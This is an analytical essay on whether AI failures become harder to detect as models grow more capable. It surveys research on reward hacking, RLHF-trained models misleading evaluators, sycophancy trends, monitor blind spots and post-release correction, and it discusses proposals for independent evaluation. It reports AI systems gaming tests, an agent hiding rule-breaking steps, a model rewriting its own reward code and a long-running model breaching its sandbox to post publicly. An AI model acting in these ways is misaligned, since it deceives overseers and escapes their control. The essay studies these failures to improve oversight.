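In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that harm sometimes grew with ability. They trained agents in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game, using nine deliberately imperfect rewards. With five of the nine, larger networks did worse at the real goal, and in four of those cases performance on that goal dropped sharply at a particular size.

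In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars merging onto a highway and was rewarded for average speed instead of average journey time. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the merging cars altogether so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. Suppose letting one car in slows 20 others from 55 to 50 miles an hour over a five-mile stretch. If that car waits for an hour instead, average speed rises from 50 to 52.4 miles an hour, but the average journey lengthens from 6 minutes to about 8. A developer who had tested only small networks would have had no warning, because speed and journey time had improved together up to that point.

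Larger networks did not cause this damage with the other four rewards. In the video game, agents rewarded for surviving without shooting also scored more points as their networks grew.

Both studies used models far weaker than today's, and tests on recent models give conflicting results on whether more capable models take more shortcuts. When Zhong and colleagues gave eight models impossible coding tasks, the more capable ones generally did, but the rate fell within the Claude family. On repairs made impossible by one wrong expected value in the tests, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, while the newer Opus 4.1 passed 54% and Sonnet 4 passed 48%. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no exploits by Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, compared with rates of 0.6% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two 4.5 models also completed more of the tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet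 did.

That trend does not hold across companies. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than any of these models, yet METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Ability alone evidently does not determine how often a model cheats. What developers reward and penalise in training probably matters more, though none of these tests isolates its effect.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, ranging in size from a small file parser to the core of an operating system. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then combined the features as a user would. Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, so those scores did not separate good models from poor ones. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller.

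The gap also widened as jobs got larger. The level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. If a new model lowers that level by 10 points for jobs of any given size, but users respond by giving it jobs with ten times as much code, the level will be 17 points higher than before.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong. An agent that tried to make the features work together and failed would leave the same gap. Some agents clearly did game the tests, including one whose 2,900-line "compiler" had memorised the test inputs. But the difference between gaming the tests and failing at the task hardly matters to a user who sees only the visible tests.

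*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text-based games with built-in exploits. In most cases, the models used the exploits more as the games got harder. If the same holds for office work, a more capable model will cheat less on the jobs people already give it, but its cheating will increase again as they give it harder ones.

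### Making wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides stronger evidence that training on human approval makes errors harder to see. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another model wrote short programs. People judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether a model had produced them before or after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten student programmers had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

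The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest available tests, which resembled the checks the students tended to run.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
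|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more accurate after training. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance at choosing between the two answers.

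The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on a few quick tests of their own, which its faulty programs often passed. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the others, so they had not become careless.

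When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Developers who check a model by reading a few of its answers can make the same mistakes as the evaluators.

The experiment shows an effect of training rather than ability, since both models had about 7 billion parameters and the researchers did not compare stronger models with weaker ones. Three minutes is also very little time for a passage of several thousand words. A reviewer with an afternoon would have caught more, but few users spend that long before rating a response.

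Recent models can argue more persuasively than early AI systems, which were on average no more persuasive than people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent systems with a range of human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. The AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than did elite debaters, who had prepared in advance and included four world champions. In a test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for one with a professional fundraiser.

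The advantage seems to have come from volume. The AI systems replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, whereas the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. An AI system limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Persuasiveness was also more closely related to the number of factual claims than to the number of accurate ones. Listeners' sense that a partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

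Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI systems to persuade, which a chatbot doesn't do when it answers a question about tax. The effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. But a developer who collects ratings straight after a conversation collects them when the effect is largest.

### Whether the harm takes longer to appear

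No published study appears to have followed the users of successive models for long enough to tell whether harms take longer to appear as models improve.

Only a handful of studies exist, and they cover single products or specially built chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less contact with people, and through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the nearly two-thirds of participants who dropped out, but they had not assigned anyone to use the app, so other changes in people's lives could explain the link.

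*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives stronger evidence, though over a shorter period. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. The sycophantic version made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. A rating of a single conversation would miss this effect.

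These results make it plausible that some harms build up slowly, but they aren't evidence that harms from newer models build up more slowly than harms from older ones did. Frequent updates make the comparison difficult, because anyone who uses a chatbot for a year will probably talk to several versions of it.

Slow harms may still come to dominate even if ability has no effect on them, because developers find and fix the quick ones first.

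### Lower sycophancy scores

Sycophancy is the failure with the longest record across generations of models. In early work cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. In summer 2025, Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's, and was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all except o3.

Several newer models score better on sycophancy. Anthropic reports that it reduced sycophancy in its Claude 4.5 models, which scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 in automated audits. Sycophancy in relationship advice later fell by half between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and other subjects improved too. OpenAI measured a similarly large fall when it moved to GPT-5. Both companies had set out to reduce a known fault and, by their own measures of their own products, succeeded.

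Outside researchers see less progress on sycophancy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) followed three generations of Google's Gemini and found that the average sycophancy score rose from 1.43 in version 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared many companies' models by release date. The first few were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, and the slight rise since 2024 could be due to chance. These results are evidence that sycophancy is neither steadily worsening nor going away as models improve.

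The answer can depend on the test used. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that two well-known tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic on a test of agreement about facts and the least sycophantic on a test of whether models protect users' self-image.

A model may also score lower on sycophancy because it changes its position less often in general. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position because the user held it with how often they adopted one because a reliable source held it. Models that adopted users' positions less often also tended to adopt the source's positions less often. To tell whether a new model had improved, a developer would need to test both.

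### Automated review and repair

AI systems can also check far more conversations than people can, as Anthropic's classifiers did when they looked for sycophantic advice.

Classifiers also have blind spots, so a change in style can look like an improvement. Suppose an old model flatters users in 10% of conversations, openly in 8% and subtly in 2%. A classifier that catches 90% of the open flattery and 30% of the subtle kind flags 7.8% of conversations. If a new model also flatters users in 10% of conversations, but openly in 2% and subtly in 8%, the same classifier flags only 4.2%. The developer would see the measured rate fall by almost half, even though the new model flatters users just as often.

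Some tools for catching errors may also work only on artificial cases. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but the one they tested did little better than chance on errors that came from training on approval. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models.

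The most encouraging result on repairing failures comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents tried to fix ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, invented training methods and tried them on a small open model for up to 48 hours. They kept whatever scored best on three to five benchmarks without damaging the model's general ability.

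In all ten cases, the best-scoring method also reduced the failure on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked when another AI system questioned the repaired model over several turns. The agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed ideas. This comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had one attempt and the agents' result was the best of about 150.

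Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules.

If these results extend to the largest commercial models, developers could soon repair a known failure within days. They would first need people to build and check benchmarks for that failure, as people did in this work before the agents began. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

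A failure that nobody has named has no benchmark. Before Han and colleagues read their chatbot's replies, nobody would have thought to test how often it said goodbye. Naming a failure does not guarantee that developers will test for it. Researchers had documented sycophancy well before April 2025, but OpenAI still did not measure it in its launch checks.

Automated researchers might eventually look for new failures themselves, but their work would be harder to score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on hard-to-supervise tasks, these researchers could produce compelling results with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that was still unsafe. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators made much the same mistake on a small scale.

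### A measurement that would settle the question

A developer or an outside institute could keep old models available and test them beside each new one:

1. Give every model the same mix of real requests, including long tasks and personal questions.
2. Have experts with plenty of time decide which outputs are faulty, without knowing which model wrote them. They should record any kind of fault, not only those on a list.
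3. Have ordinary users and reviewers judge the same outputs at their usual speed.
4. For each model, work out how many outputs are faulty and what share of the faulty ones the quick judges accept.

Researchers would need about 350 faulty outputs from each model to reliably detect a rise in that share from 30% to 40%. If one output in ten is faulty, the experts must check about 3,500 outputs per model to find that many. This is expensive, but it costs much less than training a model.

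Some of the quick judges should work without help and others with the best AI tools available at the time. If the unaided judges miss more failures with each model generation but those with tools do not, models are becoming more convincing but detection is keeping up. If both groups miss more, detection is falling behind.

Slow harms need a different test. The developer randomly assigns willing users to an old or a new model for several months and asks about their lives as well as their satisfaction. Dates of discovery are a poor substitute because the known faults of a recent model are necessarily those that surfaced quickly, so detection would appear to get faster every year.

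Experts can miss faults too, and if they do so more often with new models, the measurement will show an improvement that did not happen. Researchers could check for this by planting known faults in the outputs and counting how many the experts find. This check would probably still overestimate the experts' ability, because planted faults may be easier to find than those a model has learned through training on people's approval.

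## How much correction after release can be relied on

Developers release new models without waiting for such comparisons. They expect to find and fix many of the faults once the models are in use, and some have argued publicly that this approach is safer.

### The case for releasing gradually

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gives the fullest version of the argument. OpenAI once expected powerful AI to arrive in a single jump, so out of caution it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks people can learn from each one how to make the next one safe. It calls releasing systems in this way iterative deployment, and holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

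Real use can also correct a developer's guesses about what the dangers are. OpenAI opened its models to outside programmers in 2020 and reported about two years later that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. OpenAI has also argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable systems. Cursor's engineers make a similar argument about coding agents.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the best example. OpenAI ran a limited trial among its own staff of a model built to work alone for long periods. In one task, it told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

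OpenAI paused access and built new tests from such incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest to be minor. It then restored limited access.

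This is one company's account of its own work, but it is good evidence that limited use can reveal faults that tests miss. It supports closely monitoring a small trial more than releasing a model publicly and then checking usage figures. OpenAI was watching for violations of instructions, which it could detect even when users were satisfied. The company also accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release, and that lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

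### The argument from misleading signals

The objection to relying on correction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer corrects a fault only if some signal indicates that something is wrong.
2. Developers largely rely on signals that they also optimise.
3. Some failures improve those signals.
4. Those failures therefore persist unless the developer has an independent signal.

The first premise is almost true by definition, since correcting a fault means finding it and fixing it. But a fault can also disappear by chance when a developer replaces a model for other reasons, so the conclusion should be only that such failures tend to persist.

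The second premise is an empirical claim that is truer of some companies than others. It held for the GPT-4o update of April 2025, when OpenAI used ratings both to train the model and to test it. It holds less well for GPT-5, because OpenAI counted sycophantic replies in its trials. But a sycophancy score also stops being independent if the developer trains against it or uses it to choose between versions. The tests OpenAI built from its incidents carry the same risk. OpenAI rightly compared results on these tests with behaviour in actual use, and reports that better results went with safer behaviour.

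The third premise is also empirical, and there is strong evidence that these metrics count some failures as success. People gave higher ratings to chatbots that endorsed them, and chatbots' needy farewells kept users chatting. Nobody knows what proportion of all failures are like this. Some raise the metric at first but eventually lower it, as Google's extra advertisements did.

The conclusion follows if an independent signal means one that doesn't look better as a result of the failure. Such a signal doesn't guarantee a fix, because a company can see the fault and still prefer the metric. But many products already get independent signals from journalists, accountants and users who mock a chatbot online. The practical question is how often such signals exist and how soon they arrive.

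OpenAI's general approach is to use several safeguards, so that a fault causes harm only if all of them miss it. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each misses 18% of faults. If the misses are independent, only 0.6% of faults get past all three. Now suppose people like a tenth of the faults, and each safeguard misses 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each safeguard still misses 18% overall, but 7.4% of faults get past all three, and people like almost all of those. Adding another safeguard helps much less if it depends on the same people's approval.

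### Christiano on getting what is measured

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends the argument from single products to whole societies. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that machine learning improves persuasion much faster than it improves advice, because trial and error needs a quick measure of success. A campaign can test which messages persuade people to vote for a candidate, but it has no quick way to measure whether it has helped them work out if they should. Similarly, a police force that aims to reduce complaints could end up suppressing them.

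Christiano accepts that correction would work for a while, as people noticed problems, improved the proxies and added restrictions. But once the systems became too complicated for people to correct unaided, people would need machines to do the correcting, and would have to choose those machines by some measurable result. If they chose the machine that left the fewest detected faults, they might get one that was bad at detecting faults.

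In a reply to the essay, Donald Hobson argues that a system that learns by trial and error must cause trouble several times before it learns what it can get away with. If it lengthens crime-report forms to reduce reported crime, people will soon notice and stop it. After enough such failures, they will also be slower to put these systems in charge. This is roughly what happened when ChatGPT praised the soggy cereal café. Such correction is less likely when the flattery is calm, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments called the endorsing chatbot "objective".

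Carl Shulman's reply is harder to answer. He expects people who have fairly well-aligned AI to use it immediately to build better-aligned AI and to reverse things like feeds that maximise clicks. That would make a long, uncorrected decline unlikely, although he thinks people who had lost the power to reverse things would go on to lose nearly all control. Chen and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten known failures, and the results give his optimism some support. But people had already identified those failures and wanted to fix them. Facebook's managers already had a way to weaken the boost for divisive posts, and better tools would not have made them want to use it.

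In the same discussion, Christiano gave a median forecast that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His essay describes what failure would probably look like if they didn't.

### Wentworth on problems that stay hidden

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) discusses why the usual cycle of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and improving it might break down. In his main example, a software executive rewards programmers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently. Customers have the same trouble as before, and later problems go unnoticed.

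Wentworth argues that training an AI system on human approval also removes the faults people notice and favours behaviour whose faults they overlook, even if the system is not very capable. Wen and colleagues later found this pattern in small models.

He also describes problems that nobody thinks to look for. Someone might ask a future AI system for a cheap fusion generator, find that it works and publish the plans without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Testing how well it generates power would not answer that question. Leaded petrol was a slower case. It made engines run more smoothly, and the damage took decades of wide use to appear.

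Wentworth himself raises the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time, yet humanity has survived. He replies that the problems usually come out after a disaster, and that 20th-century technology made it hard for a disaster to kill everyone. This reply concedes much of the objection, because a harmful chatbot update is survivable and people can still fix the problem when they find it afterwards.

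A better objection is that researchers can often expose a hidden problem in a laboratory. Wen and colleagues knew the correct answers, so they could count the errors that their evaluators accepted. Zhong and colleagues designed tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Developers can iterate on a problem once such a test exists. But somebody must first suspect the problem and then persuade the company to run the test.

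*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a 2025 response to Wentworth, asks whether careful iteration could turn an AI system that mostly accepts correction into one that fully does. It gives limited reassurance, because its author thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and would probably fail.

In his essay, Wentworth argues that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where correction doesn't work, because if it works for AI, people will probably survive without extra help. He doesn't claim that correction usually fails.

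### Harms that a late fix cannot undo

If a shop discovers after a year that its agent has been refunding too much, it can fix the agent and absorb the loss. If a chatbot contributes to a user's death, a later fix can protect others but can't help that user. If a disaster left people unable to control AI systems at all, they couldn't fix those systems afterward.

Even a quick response may come too late to undo what a model has done. An OpenAI model posted publicly on GitHub about a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record entries cite it. The model had released a useful technique, but if it had released private data, OpenAI could not have recalled that either.

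Suppose a fault costs users £1 million a month until the developer fixes it. Finding it after two years instead of three months adds £21 million to the loss, which the developer could repay. If the fault instead has a 1% chance each month of causing a permanent disaster, the chance that the disaster has happened is 3% after three months and 21% after two years. In the other 79% of cases, the developer has two years of good metrics and no disaster, and may well conclude that the system is safe.

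The argument from misleading signals therefore matters most when harm is permanent. When harm is reversible, a misleading metric delays the correction and increases the total damage. Companies also often learn of a hidden fault from the first serious accident, which is too late if nobody can recover from that accident.

### From flattery to loss of control

The evidence on flattery does not show that AI systems will cause a disaster of that size. It suggests one only by analogy, because in both cases training favours behaviour that looks good to whoever judges it. But a chatbot can flatter people without any aim of its own, and its developer can withdraw it, as OpenAI did within days. Catastrophic misalignment usually means a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and that can prevent them from stopping it.

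In the second half of his essay, Christiano suggests how training could produce such a system. A system that sought influence would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to gain influence. If developers selected systems that seemed nice, they would favour the ones best at seeming nice. He says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that the traditional fears about AGI concern agents very different from today's models. If that is right, neither OpenAI's failure to catch sycophancy in April 2025 nor its later success in reducing it is much evidence about the danger from such agents.

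The analogy would become evidence if models trained to please users also deceived or evaded their overseers in quite different tasks, especially if more capable models did so more often. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested part of this by training a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattering users' political views, and then giving it access to the code that set its reward. The model rewrote that code in about one trial in 700, though it had never been trained to. The rate is low, and the training also rewarded cruder kinds of cheating, so flattery alone may not have this effect. OpenAI's long-running model did evade restrictions, but the company attributes this to the model's persistence and does not mention training on approval.

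### Signals that the developer does not optimise

Several proposals would give developers or the public another way to learn of failures. They differ in which failures they could detect and in who would control them.

| Signal | What it could detect | What it would probably miss | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch veto by expert staff | Odd behaviour that no test covers | Slow harms, and faults the experts also like | The developer |
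| Evaluators inside the company | Faults in training, safeguards and internal use | Harm in users' private conversations | The developer grants access |
| Incident reports | Harm that users, relatives or others recognise | Slight harm to many people | Whoever runs the register |
| Researchers' access to data | Small effects across many users | Effects that the data don't record | The developer, unless a law requires access |
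| Audits required by law | Broken rules and false statements | Harm that no rule covers | A court or regulator, though the company may pay |

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to act on expert testers' warnings, but these warnings will often be wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 updates have a hidden fault, and testers object to 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. They will object to 6 faulty updates and 18 sound ones, so a strict veto would block three sound updates for each faulty one. A developer would do better to respond to an objection by designing a specific test and holding the launch until the result is in.

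Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies has made the most progress since September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outsiders access similar to that of employees and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this could help. Outside testers have often received only the finished model, shortly before its release. With that access, they could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, and they can't judge whether the company's own monitoring works. Apollo has an interest in this because it has been preparing to do the work itself.

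Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

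The METR team cannot see customer data, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protects users' privacy, but it also prevents the evaluators from reading conversations in which the AI flatters people or they become dependent on it. The evaluators could still check whether Anthropic tests for flattery and dependence and what it does with the results. To find out how common these problems are, they would need either figures from Anthropic's own classifiers or conversations volunteered by users.

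OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He hopes this first phase will lead to more.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Some staff at Facebook and YouTube saw problems but lacked the authority to decide what to launch. Apollo's principles concern models that covertly work against their developers, so an evaluator could follow the principles fully without ever looking at flattery or compulsive use.

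People other than satisfied users, such as a parent, a doctor or an accountant who finds incorrect refunds, can file incident reports about harm that doesn't show up in ratings. But somebody has to recognise the harm and connect it to the AI system. If a feature raised the share of users who stop seeing their friends from 10% to 11%, no individual could tell that the feature was responsible, so nobody would report it.

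Researchers could detect that change by comparing about 15,000 randomly chosen users who have the feature with the same number who don't. A large platform has that many users in almost every A/B test, but an outside team would struggle to recruit them. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. For this comparison, the company would also have to collect new data on how often users saw their friends.

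The same law requires those platforms to pay for an independent audit each year. A company can't cancel this kind of audit, or a court-ordered one like Meta's, when the findings become awkward. But auditors mostly check whether a company follows rules, so a company whose chatbot flatters its users can pass if no rule covers flattery.

A more useful rule would make the company run long holdouts, survey the users in them about their lives, and show the auditor every update that raised its main metric but worsened the survey results. The auditor would have to change some of the questions each year and keep the new ones secret until the survey. Otherwise, the company could start choosing updates by the answers.
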